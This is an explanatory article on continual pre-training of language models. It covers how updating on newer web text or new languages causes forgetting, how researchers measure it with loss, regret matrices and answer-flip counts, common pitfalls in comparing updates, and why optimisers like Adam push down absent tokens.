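# Continual pre-training of language models on new web text and new languages: forgetting and token budgets

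## What continual pre-training is and why it is done

Continual pre-training, also called "continued pretraining" or "CPT", means taking a language model that has finished its main training and resuming that training on new text. Developers do it to update a model with recent web text, to add a language that the first training covered thinly, or to strengthen the model in a field such as programming or law. It usually costs far less than building a new model, but training on the new text can damage abilities the model already had, a problem researchers call forgetting.

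### How a language model trains

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. In pre-training, a program feeds text to the model, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually come next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. A full run repeats this for trillions of tokens.

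Each nudge aims to reduce a number called the loss. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, write the loss on a passage of $T$ tokens as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $P$ is the probability that the model gave it, having seen everything before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5 percent. Cutting the loss by 0.1 raises that typical probability by roughly a tenth, so differences that look tiny in a table of losses can be worth having.

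A model can also score well on a passage simply because it was trained on that passage. Developers therefore set some text aside, never train on it, and compute the model's average loss on it. This held-out loss is the basic measure used throughout the subject. The big laboratories rarely publish theirs, but in November 2026 OpenAI released held-out losses on code for its base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. A base model has finished pre-training but has not yet learned to follow instructions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interpreted the results as evidence that pre-training continues to improve models.

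The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. Developers normally raise it quickly at the start of a run and then lower it, so the steps near the end are usually very small. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Developers save many during a run, and any of them can be the starting point for further training.

Pre-training text comes largely from the web, much of it from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has published dated collections of web pages, called crawl snapshots, for well over a decade. FineWeb, a widely used English training set, condenses 96 of these snapshots into about 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on dated text has a knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. In September 2026, Jozefiak's *How Stale Is Your AI?* compared the cutoffs and release dates of 20 models. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026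 with a cutoff in February 2026, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026 with a cutoff in January 2025, about thirteen months before its release.

### Retraining, fine-tuning and looking facts up

In practice, continual pre-training means loading a checkpoint and continuing to train it with the same next-token loss on new text. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) notes that small open-source training programs such as nanoGPT already allow this, but warns that updating every weight without protecting the model's old abilities can cause forgetting.

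Training from scratch uses the same loss as continual pre-training but starts from random weights, so the model has to relearn everything the old model had learned. However, if the old and new text are mixed from the start, there is no earlier training to forget. Researchers therefore use such a model as the standard for comparison and call it the retraining baseline.

Instruction fine-tuning belongs to post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. It trains on pairs of instructions and good responses, and the loss counts only the response tokens. The data sets are also much smaller. Further stages of post-training, with their own objectives, normally adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. Roughly, continual pre-training changes the knowledge and skills a model can draw on, and post-training changes how it behaves. It is hard to tell from a new version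 number which one a developer has done. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, appears to share its base with Kimi K3 and to differ mainly in post-training, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

The line between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest. When the national programme AI Singapore continued the pre-training of two Nvidia models for Southeast Asian languages, it heavily favoured instruction data, worked reasoning and translated sentence pairs over ordinary web pages (*SEA-LION-v4.8*, 2026). The starting point is not always a base model either. Thomson Reuters built its Thomson models from one that already followed instructions, according to Interfaze's *Thomson 1.0 Small*, which raises other difficulties.

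A third alternative is to store new facts outside the model. When a question arrives, the system looks up the relevant facts and adds them to the model's input. *DYNA* (2026) describes a version that stores them in a knowledge graph, a network of facts joined by their relations. The model's weights don't change, so it cannot forget what it learned earlier. This method is plainly better for a price list or yesterday's football results, and the model can use new facts as soon as they are stored.

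But a look-up only supplies text for the model to work with. It does little for a model that handles Khmer badly, and it does not improve the model's underlying predictions, which matter to later training. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model by continuing the pre-training of an open model on a mix heavy in code and then applying reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards successful attempts at a task. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, reports that a lower loss in continued pre-training led to better results in reinforcement learning.

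### Newer web text and added languages

Much of the research aims either to move a model's knowledge cutoff forward by training on more recent web text, or to improve the model in a language it handles poorly by training on text in that language. The two uses differ technically in the size of the distribution shift, meaning how much the new text differs from the old. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien et al., 2024) treats a newer web scrape as a weak shift and a new language as a strong one.

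The economic case for continual pre-training is the same for new web text and new languages. For a model of a given size, the cost of training grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Suppose a model was first trained on 10 trillion tokens and its owner wants to add 500 billion new ones on four occasions. Retraining from scratch on everything each time means processing 10.5, then 11, then 11.5, then 12 trillion tokens, 45 trillion in all. Continuing from the last checkpoint means processing 2 trillion, or 4 trillion if half of each run is old text mixed in to protect against forgetting (a technique called replay). These totals assume that the first model already exists and leave out the cost of training it.

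Updates on newer web text can be even smaller relative to the original training. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open models of 1 to 8 billion weights, originally trained on about 2 to 15 trillion tokens. Their updates used 6 or 40 billion tokens, at most about 2 percent of the original count, and ran on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Only 30 to 40 percent of the addresses in their web snapshots had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The rest were pages from earlier crawls, some of them since changed, so a new snapshot contains a good deal of old material.

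Adding a language to an existing model saves training because the model's other abilities do not need to be taught again. A model that can already program, do arithmetic and answer questions about chemistry in English has abilities that the developer hopes to keep and make available in Tamil or Lao. AI Singapore trained its larger model, which has 120 billion weights, on 33.5 billion further tokens in just under eight days on 32 processors. Nvidia had used 25 trillion tokens to train the original, according to *Open-Source Speed Demon*, a DeepLearning.AI article, so the update used about 0.13 percent as many. Starting again would also run into a shortage of text, because trillions of tokens do not exist in the region's smaller languages.

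Another reason for continual pre-training is that most companies that release a model's weights do not release its training text. An outside team that wants a better Burmese model therefore cannot retrain on the old and new text together, even if it could afford to. It can either continue training someone else's checkpoint or train a much weaker model of its own.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether continuing to train a model gives a worse result than retraining it. They continued models on hundreds of billions of new tokens, mixing in some old text and raising and then lowering the learning rate again, and compared them with models trained from scratch on both the old and new text. The continued models roughly matched the retrained ones on final loss and average benchmark score, using a fraction of the computing. However, the largest model had 10 billion weights,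 and at that size they tested only the weak shift. They tested a new language, German, on a model of 405 million weights, which is tiny by present standards.

### The trade-off between old text and new

Write $\theta$ for the weights, $L_{\text{old}}$ for the held-out loss on the kind of text the model first trained on, and $L_{\text{new}}$ for the held-out loss on the new kind. The problem of continual pre-training then fits on one line:

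$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda\,L_{\text{old}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta) \quad \text{when the run itself reduces} \quad r\,L_{\text{old}}(\theta) + (1-r)\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta), \;\; r < \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is how much the developer cares about the old text, and $r$ is the replay share, the fraction of the run's tokens that are old text. The two differ because old text takes as much compute to process as new text, but the model learns less from it. A company adding Vietnamese to an English assistant may care about both languages equally ($\lambda = 0.5$) and still want nine tokens in ten to be Vietnamese ($r = 0.1$). If it includes no English, $r = 0$, and nothing in the training data corrects steps that help Vietnamese but harm English.

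Choosing $\lambda$ is a judgement about what the model is for, so two teams can reasonably disagree about whether an update with the same pair of losses was a success. The starting checkpoint's losses are fixed, so the weighted sum improves only when the fall in the new loss (the adaptation), multiplied by its weight, exceeds the rise in the old loss (the forgetting), multiplied by its weight.

Psychologists and computer scientists studied this tension long before language models and call it the stability–plasticity dilemma. A system that learns new material easily is liable to overwrite the old, while one stable enough to keep the old learns slowly. Ibrahim and colleagues, who call it the rigidity–plasticity dilemma, describe both failures in language models. A model that resumes training at the tiny final learning rate of its first run adapts poorly, so most of the money spent on new text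 is wasted. A model trained at a high learning rate on only new text gets worse at what it could already do.

A developer can easily avoid either forgetting or failing to learn new material alone. For example, a model that gets no further training forgets nothing. Avoiding both is hard because learning new material tends to cause forgetting, though not always. Training on new text sometimes improves performance on old tasks too, which Chen and colleagues call backward transfer. This is most plausible when the old and new text overlap heavily, as successive web snapshots do.

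### From small networks to trillions of tokens

Research on forgetting in neural networks began in 1989, when the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*. They trained a small network on sums that involved adding one, then on sums that involved adding two, and found that the second round of training severely damaged its performance on the first. For the next three decades, most work on the problem used small networks and short sequences of separate tasks. Researchers still start from the 1989 result, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) cites the paper.

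Research on continual pre-training of language models began in earnest around 2020. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues took RoBERTa, which learns by filling in hidden words rather than predicting the next one, and continued its pre-training on text from particular fields. They called this domain-adaptive pre-training. Studies of this kind used fairly small data sets, which Ibrahim and colleagues put below 10 billion tokens in their survey of domain-specific work.

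Continual pre-training runs grew larger from 2023. That year, Evangelia Gogoulou and colleagues studied models trained on English, Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian in turn, with 73 billion tokens for each language, and Ibrahim's group published a first version of its experiments. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek continued pre-training an existing model on 6 trillion tokens to improve its programming, and the model kept most of its ability in ordinary language. Many models then in use had originally been trained on fewer tokens.

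Continual pre-training can use about as many tokens as the original run, as it did for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early 2026. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, has about a trillion weights and was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports that the developers took a checkpoint from near the end of that run and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens, this time text and images together, with extra emphasis on code. This roughly doubled the token count, but Moonshot didn't have to repeat the first 15 trillion. The update used about 2,500 times as many tokens as the smallest one that Öncel and colleagues tried. Cursor then used Kimi K2.5 as the starting point for Composer 2, so that model's weights have been through at least three successive rounds of pre-training at two companies.

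## How forgetting is measured

Developers measure forgetting by comparing checkpoints from before and after the new training to see what the later one does worse. The measures range from a single average over millions of tokens to changes in individual answers, and they can give conflicting results for the same two checkpoints.

### The rise in loss on old text

The simplest measure is to compute the held-out loss on old text with both checkpoints and subtract. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, do this for several kinds of old text and average the differences:

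$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{d \in \mathcal{E}} \big[L_{\text{after}}(d) - L_{\text{before}}(d)\big], \qquad \text{learning} = L_{\text{before}}(\text{new}) - L_{\text{after}}(\text{new})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of old domains, such as English prose or mathematics, and $L(d)$ is the loss on domain $d$. When a model with 410 million weights trained on 40 million tokens from one new domain at a time, its forgetting was 0.043 nats after mathematics, 0.080 after code and 0.657 after Korean. $\mathcal{E}$ always excludes the domain the model has just trained on, so the three figures come from slightly different test text.

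The average can hide forgetting in individual domains. If the loss rises by 0.1 on English and falls by 0.1 on code, the formula gives zero even though the model has become worse on English. Reporting each domain separately avoids this.

Many papers report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4, meaning the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A rise of $\Delta L$ in the loss multiplies perplexity by $e^{\Delta L}$, so the mathematics run raised perplexity by about 4 percent and the Korean run by about 93 percent.

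Perplexity over all tokens is an insensitive test of factual knowledge, because most tokens are ordinary words that any competent model predicts equally well. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 114 monthly crawl snapshots, therefore also measures perplexity on only the proper nouns in Wikipedia passages. It scores passages that changed between two versions of Wikipedia separately from passages that stayed the same.

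It is hard to tell from a rise in loss how serious the forgetting is. *Forgetting in Language Models* converts the rise into a compute multiplier. A multiplier of 90 percent means the updated model has the loss it would have had after pre-training on 10 percent fewer tokens. Estimating the multiplier requires the model's loss at several token counts. For a related comparison between training algorithms, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) interpolates linearly after taking logarithms of both loss and compute.

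Suppose a model reached a loss of 2.10 nats after 1 trillion tokens and 2.00 after 2 trillion, and an update then raises its loss on old text to 2.01. On the straight line, 2.01 corresponds to 1.86 trillion tokens, so the multiplier is 93 percent and the update has undone about 140 billion tokens of pre-training. A rise to 2.05 gives 70 percent. Small changes in loss correspond to many tokens because loss falls very slowly late in pre-training. This also makes the multiplier sensitive to noise. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* estimates that identical runs differ by about 0.1 percent in final loss, which in this example corresponds to about 1.4 percent of the tokens. An outside team that has only the final weights has no loss curve to interpolate on.

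### The regret matrix

One subtraction is enough for one update. A developer who updates a model every month has many checkpoints and many months of text to test them on, so the results form a grid. Li and colleagues write $E_{i,j}$ for the log-perplexity (the loss) of the model trained up to month $i$ and tested on text from month $j$. Some months are simply harder to predict than others, so they subtract the loss $E_j^{*}$ of the retraining baseline for the full set of months:

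$$R_{i,j} = E_{i,j} - E_j^{*}$$

The result is called the regret, and lower is better. Three averages summarise the matrix. The in-distribution score is the mean of the diagonal, where the test text comes from the month the model has just trained on. The backward score is the mean of the cells below the diagonal, which cover earlier months. The forward score is the mean of the cells above it, which cover later months.

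Here is an invented example with three yearly updates. Each cell gives the loss, with the regret in brackets.

| Model trained up to | 2022 text | 2023 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.03 (0.03) | 2.20 (0.10) | 2.21 (0.16) |
| 2023 | 2.08 (0.08) | 2.12 (0.02) | 2.16 (0.11) |
| 2024 | 2.13 (0.13) | 2.16 (0.06) | 2.06 (0.01) |
| Retraining baseline | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.05 |

The in-distribution score is (0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.02, so each update learned its own year almost as well as the baseline did. The backward score is (0.08 + 0.13 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.09, and the forward score is (0.10 + 0.16 + 0.11) / 3 = 0.12. In the 2024 row, the final model has a higher raw loss on 2023 text (2.16) than on 2022 text (2.13), but 2023 is the harder year. After subtracting the baseline loss, the regret is larger on 2022 text, so the model forgot more of that year.

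The backward score measures the level of performance rather than the change, so it also counts text that the model never learned well. The forgetting rate, from older continual-learning research, measures only how much the model loses of what it once learned. Chen and colleagues define it as the drop from a model's best earlier performance on each task to its final performance, averaged over all tasks except the last. In the table above, the loss rises from 2.03 to 2.13 in the 2022 column and from 2.12 to 2.16 in the 2023 column, so the forgetting rate is (0.10 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.07.

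A regret of zero means only that the model matches one particular baseline. *TiC-LM* trained its baseline on 220 billion tokens and some of its continued models on 440 billion, so a few of those models' in-distribution regrets were slightly negative.

### Counting individual answers

A model's loss can rise without causing any wrong answers. Its accuracy can also rise even though it has forgotten some facts, so testers ask the checkpoints from before and after the new training the same questions and compare their answers. Öncel and colleagues call a change from wrong to right acquisition and a change from right to wrong forgetting. The share of questions acquired minus the share forgotten equals the change in accuracy.

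Take 100 invented questions about events before the knowledge cutoff:

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 46 | 14 |
| Wrong before | 22 | 18 |

Accuracy on the 100 questions about old knowledge rises from 60 to 68 percent after the update, but the model loses 14 of the 60 answers it previously got right. Reporting only the average would hide this loss. The denominator matters when comparing papers, because the same loss is 14 percent of all questions but 23 percent of those the model originally answered correctly.

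Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue for this kind of count because facts are not interchangeable: remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They also correct for luck. On a question with $k$ options, they assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. Each lucky guess then goes with $k-1$ unlucky ones, so a model with accuracy $a$ got a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions right by luck. Some of these turn wrong later through a worse guess, with nothing forgotten. The correction subtracts the expected number of such flips:

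$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\!\left(F - \frac{(1-a_{\text{before}})(1-a_{\text{after}})}{k-1},\; 0\right)$$

where $F$ is the raw share of questions that went from right to wrong. If the 100 questions have four options each, the expected share of lucky flips is 0.40 × 0.32 / 3, or 4.3 percent, and forgetting drops from 14 to 9.7 percent. Acquisition shrinks by the same amount, from 22 to 17.7, so the net gain is still 8 points.

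With true/false questions the correction is far larger. The expected share becomes 0.40 × 0.32, or 12.8 percent, so luck could explain almost all of the 14 flips. In the study by Öncel and colleagues, roughly 9 to 13 percent of the old true/false questions went from right to wrong in each of the six models, and applying the correction to the accuracies they report removes most or all of these flips. The correction probably removes too many, because the formula assumes that the two checkpoints guess independently, whereas a lightly updated model is likely to repeat many of its old guesses. The true figure presumably lies between the raw count and the corrected one, and the gap is smaller for questions with more options.

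Accuracy is also misleading when one answer is more common than the other. If 60 of 100 statements are false, a model that always answers "false" scores 60 percent. Öncel and colleagues therefore prefer macro-F1, which computes a score for each possible answer and averages the scores with equal weight. Each score combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with the share of cases with that answer that it identifies. The model that always answers "false" gets 0.75 for "false" and 0 for "true", so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

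### What standard benchmark suites miss

Most papers also report a model's average score on a suite of public tests of common sense, school science, reading and similar skills. These tests are useful for detecting a broken model but poor at detecting lost facts, because the scores barely depend on which years of the web the model has read. In *TiC-LM*, training on a further decade of web text raised the average over 22 such tasks only from 48.5 to 49.9.

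An average across tasks can also stay steady while the score on one task drops. Öncel and colleagues found that the average over thirteen tasks stayed within 0.01 of the starting model every time, although one model lost 0.06 on a test of common sense. Finding no significant drop can mean that a test was too weak to detect one, so they also tested whether the change in the average was small enough to count as equivalent, a check most papers don't include. The 90 percent confidence interval for the change, from −0.001 to +0.007, fell within their margin of ±0.01.

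A small model can seem to forget little because its scores were already low. Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) note in *When to Review* that TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-weight model, scores near random on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so an update can't lower its scores much. A score can also fall even when the model still has the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised for code that answer a question about a US president and then continue with program code, which makes the answer hard for the scoring program to extract. Giving the model a few worked examples in the prompt helped.

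*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier work in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored abilities that had seemed lost. A single accuracy score therefore can't show whether an update erased knowledge or only made it harder to reach. A developer can check by testing several prompt formats, or by retraining briefly on a few old examples and measuring how quickly the score recovers. The difference may not matter in practice if the model has to ship as it is.

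### Traps when comparing updates

Methods that train less tend to forget less, so a forgetting score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the model adapted and how many tokens it was trained on. Replay complicates the comparison because old text either replaces new text within a fixed token budget or increases the total. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares methods at the same number of training tokens, plots adaptation against forgetting, and treats a run that used about twice the tokens as a separate reference. Computation can still differ at equal token counts, since the paper's own method must also compute the loss on candidate passages before choosing which to train on.

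Random variation between runs is often larger than readers expect. Han and colleagues tested a change to the training algorithm meant to reduce forgetting, and ran one Korean experiment with six random seeds, which determine a run's random choices, such as the order of the data. The change removed between 4.6 and 46.6 percent of the forgetting, depending on the seed, so a single run could have made it look either very effective or nearly useless.

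Error bars don't always include the variation between training runs. Atreya and colleagues report standard deviations of about one point or less on general benchmarks, but they acknowledge that they trained only one model per condition and varied only the evaluation seed. Their error bars therefore leave out training noise, which is the noise that matters for judging whether a method works.

Choosing the best of several runs by its test score inflates that score. If the training method had no effect and repeated runs varied around the same value with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of two runs would beat that value by about 0.006 on average, and the best of nine by about 0.015. Öncel and colleagues tried between two and nine learning rates per model and reported the best, so models with longer searches had more chances of a high score by luck. Their mean gain on recent events, 0.043,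 is too large for selection alone to explain, but selection alone could explain some of the differences between models. Thede and colleagues call picking the best point of a sweep an "oracle-like choice", because a real developer would have to pick before seeing the results. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by tuning on only the first ten of their monthly steps.

Scores below chance need an explanation before anyone interprets a change in them. Atreya and colleagues wrote their own multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU, a four-option general-knowledge test. After an update without replay, TinyLlama's accuracy fell from 54.3 to 11.7 percent on the old Wikipedia questions and rose from 13.1 to 17.0 percent on the new ones. If these questions also have four options, guessing would score about 25 percent, and with 500 questions a score of 11.7 is far too low to be bad luck. The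 cause would have to be systematic, such as a fixed preference for one answer letter or a failure to read the model's output. The fall from 54.3 shows that something went wrong, but the rise from 13.1 to 17.0 is no evidence that the model learned new facts.

A test of old facts can end up measuring what the model learned from the update, because most pages in a fresh crawl are revisits and may teach the model the same facts. Li and colleagues saw this effect without any deliberate replay. Performance on Wikipedia text from a given month often peaked years after the model had trained on that month's crawl. The effect helps a developer who only wants the model to know the facts, but one who wants to predict what will happen with less familiar text needs to test old facts that do not occur in the new corpus.

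The last trap affects anyone working with a model whose original corpus is closed. Such a team has to measure forgetting on substitute text, and Thede and colleagues explain why that can mislead. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the weights. The change in loss on some text $q$ is approximately

$$L_q(\theta_0 + \Delta) - L_q(\theta_0) \approx g_q^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H_q\,\Delta$$

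where $\theta_0$ is the starting weights, $g_q$ is the slope of the loss there and $H_q$ its curvature. Long pre-training has brought the slope close to zero on the model's own original text, so only the curvature term remains and almost any substantial movement raises the loss. The slope on substitute text is generally not zero. An update can then lower the loss by learning the style and content of the substitute, especially if the same source supplies the replay, and the model will look as if it forgot little while it loses other things. In their experiments on Qwen3.5, with text from Nvidia's Nemotron corpus as the substitute, the advantage of their method over ordinary replay was smaller on benchmark tasks than on the loss.

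A more robust alternative is to compare the two checkpoints' full predictions on each passage using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the predictions have not changed, whatever the text, so a model cannot improve its score by learning the substitute. But it counts every change as damage, including improvements. It also requires the developer to store or recompute the old model's probabilities for every possible next token. Thede and colleagues left it out for that reason, since their own method needs only one stored number per passage.

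## Why training on new text erases old abilities

Without replay, the training loss covers only new text, so nothing in it protects old predictions. Under plain gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, one step changes the loss on old text by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}}^{\top}\, g_{\text{new}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and each $g$ is a gradient, a list that gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises when that weight increases. If the two gradients mostly point the same way, the old loss falls too, which is backward transfer. If they oppose each other, the step makes old text harder to predict. Even when they are unrelated, many steps add up to a large movement, and the curvature of the old loss then raises it.

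This explains why forgetting can happen, but not why it is negligible in some runs and severe in others. Recent experiments point to three causes, which can occur in the same run. New facts change weights that old facts also use, the training algorithm steadily lowers the scores of words that the new text lacks, and a small model trained on a vast amount of text may have little spare capacity.

### Old and new facts share weights

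A language model stores different facts in overlapping sets of weights, so a change made for one fact also alters others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) sorted factual questions into those that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights always answered correctly and those it never did. They trained the model on 8,000 questions of each kind and tested it on other questions it had known. Accuracy on those rose to 93 percent while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it began to learn the unfamiliar facts. When they trained only on facts the model already knew, accuracy held steady, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from extra training.

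Forgetting depended on the names in the new facts. Invented names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" for a city, caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts. Random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost none, even with a million new facts. If the model had forgotten because it lacked capacity, both kinds of names should have caused forgetting, so the result fits interference better. A city-like name produces internal activity much like that of real city names, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece disturbs the model's answers about Milan.

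*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* works out this kind of interference in a simplified memory, where each fact $i$ has a key that retrieves its answer:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the part that all keys share, such as the wording of the question, and $e_i$ is the part specific to one fact, such as a person's name. The number $\alpha$ sets how much they share. When training adjusts the memory for $n$ new facts, the internal state $h_a$ of an old fact moves at the rate

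$$\dot{h}_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}\left(k_b^{\top}k_a\right)\delta_b \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\delta_b$ is the error signal for new fact $b$ and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error signal. The specific parts of the keys are random and almost perpendicular to each other, so any two keys overlap by about $\alpha$ and all the old facts move together.

The damage depends on how the new answers are spread over the vocabulary. If they all come from one part of it, the average error signal is large and pushes the model's answers to all facts towards that part, so the model gets old facts wrong when their answers lie elsewhere. If the new answers are spread over the whole vocabulary, the pushes mostly cancel, and the model forgets old facts only slowly, one by one.

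One experiment tested this on a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. The model first trained on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B, whose home towns, employers and other details came from separate lists. It then trained on new people whose details came from B's list. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered although the new training included nothing about A, and then declined slowly. Subtracting the shared part of the change in the model's outputs removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, so the collapse had hidden the old facts without erasing them.

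The recovery comes from the network's normalisation layers. They rescale each internal state to a fixed size, so a large shift shared across facts shrinks the part of the state that distinguishes one fact from another. Early in training, this improves the model's performance on the new facts, because their fact-specific parts still favour wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shrinking worsens its performance on them too, and training reverses the shift.

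This recovery may not happen in practice. When the researchers trained OLMo 2 1B, an open model, on invented people with randomly assigned details, its recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, recall collapsed and did not recover. The kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training does not undo it. Ordinary text has many such patterns, so training on it probably resembles training on the product data. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts.

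O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, also found that a model can retain part of what it learned about a fact even when it answers questions about that fact incorrectly. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on twenty invented facts, one after another. When each fact was presented as the same sentence in two formats, the final model correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46 percent. They also measured how much training on a fact had raised the log-probability of a sentence stating it. In the runs that repeated the same sentence, there were 54 cases where the model failed every question about an earlier fact, but a median of 69 percent of the increase remained.

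In a follow-up with ten later facts, varying the examples of the later facts raised retention of the earlier fact by 38 points, while varying the earlier fact's own examples made no clear difference. This is a reason to avoid a new corpus that repeats a few documents many times, although the experiment used short facts, not web text.

O'Neill's group tried to reduce interference directly by adding a penalty that kept successive updates from overlapping. Accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts was only slightly higher with the penalty (46.7 percent) than without it (44.4 percent). The overlap was already below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the penalty had little to remove.

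### Words missing from the new text

Adding a language creates a cruder problem, which follows from the arithmetic of training. The last layer of a language model holds an output embedding for every token in the vocabulary, a list of numbers $w_t$. To predict the next token, the model computes an internal state $h$ and gives each token the score $z_t = h^{\top}w_t$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, $p_t = e^{z_t}/\sum_s e^{z_s}$. If the correct next token is $y$, the loss is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient for each output embedding is

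$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \begin{cases}(p_t - 1)\,h & \text{if } t = y\\[2pt] p_t\,h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each training step moves the correct token's embedding towards the hidden state $h$, which raises its score, and every other embedding away from $h$, which lowers their scores. In English text, training slightly lowers the score of the token "harbour" at most positions and strongly raises it wherever the token occurs, and the two effects roughly balance. In Korean text the token hardly ever occurs, so training almost always lowers its score.

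Each push is tiny, because the model already gives "harbour" a probability near zero in a Korean sentence. Under plain gradient descent it would hardly matter. But developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, an algorithm that sets a separate step size for each weight. Adam keeps a running average of a weight's recent gradients, $\hat{m}$, and a running average of their squares, $\hat{v}$. It then changes the weight by

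$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, normally $10^{-8}$. Suppose a weight's gradient is $10^{-7}$ at every step. Then $\hat{m}$ and $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ are both $10^{-7}$, and the step is 91 percent of the learning rate. A constant gradient ten thousand times larger gives almost the same step. A gradient that keeps changing sign gives a much smaller one, because positive and negative values cancel in $\hat{m}$ but not in $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$. Adam therefore takes its largest steps where the gradient always has the same sign, however weak it is, and this is the situation of an absent token.

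Input embeddings, which the model uses to read tokens, don't have this problem because each gets a gradient only when its token occurs. When Han and colleagues trained five models on Korean, between 35 and 51 percent of the input embedding weights received no gradient, whereas every output embedding weight received some.

To test whether the drift causes forgetting, they held one group of weights at its original values throughout an update and measured how much of the forgetting disappeared. They divided the weights by location (input embeddings, output embeddings and everything else, called the body) and by the size of $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$. Each run used 40 million tokens of Korean and no replay. These are the ranges for the five models, up to 1.4 billion weights, that trained stably:

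| Weights held fixed | Forgetting removed | Change in learning of Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Output embeddings, smallest gradients | 31 to 51% | +0.1 to +5.2% |
| Input embeddings, smallest gradients | −1.5 to +1.4% | −0.5 to +9.0% |
| Body, smallest gradients | −1.3 to +2.7% | −0.5 to +8.6% |
| Body, large gradients | 26 to 57% | −1.0 to −41% |

The input row covers four models because the fifth uses the same table for input and output embeddings. Few body weights have such small gradients, so Han's team also froze as many body weights as output weights. This removed only 0.4 to 12 percent of the forgetting.

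Freezing the active part of the body removed about as much forgetting as freezing the output embeddings (last row), which complicates the paper's conclusion that forgetting is concentrated in the output embeddings. In TinyLlama it removed more, 57 percent compared with 37 percent. But freezing those body weights also prevents much of the new learning. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can prevent about a third to a half of the forgetting without giving up new learning.

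#### Counting the missing words

If absent tokens cause the drift, the new text's vocabulary should help predict it. Han and colleagues define vocabulary deficiency as the percentage of positions in old-domain test text whose correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new training text. If "harbour" occurs 12 times in the Korean corpus, every "harbour" in the English test text counts as deficient. The count needs only the model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, so a developer can do it before training.

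For the Pythia models, whose original training text is public, the deficiency was 33.9 percent for mathematics, 55.9 percent for code and 63.2 percent for Korean. Forgetting increased in the same order in all three models tested. In the model with 1.4 billion weights, it was 0.056 nats for mathematics, 0.083 for code and 0.512 for Korean.

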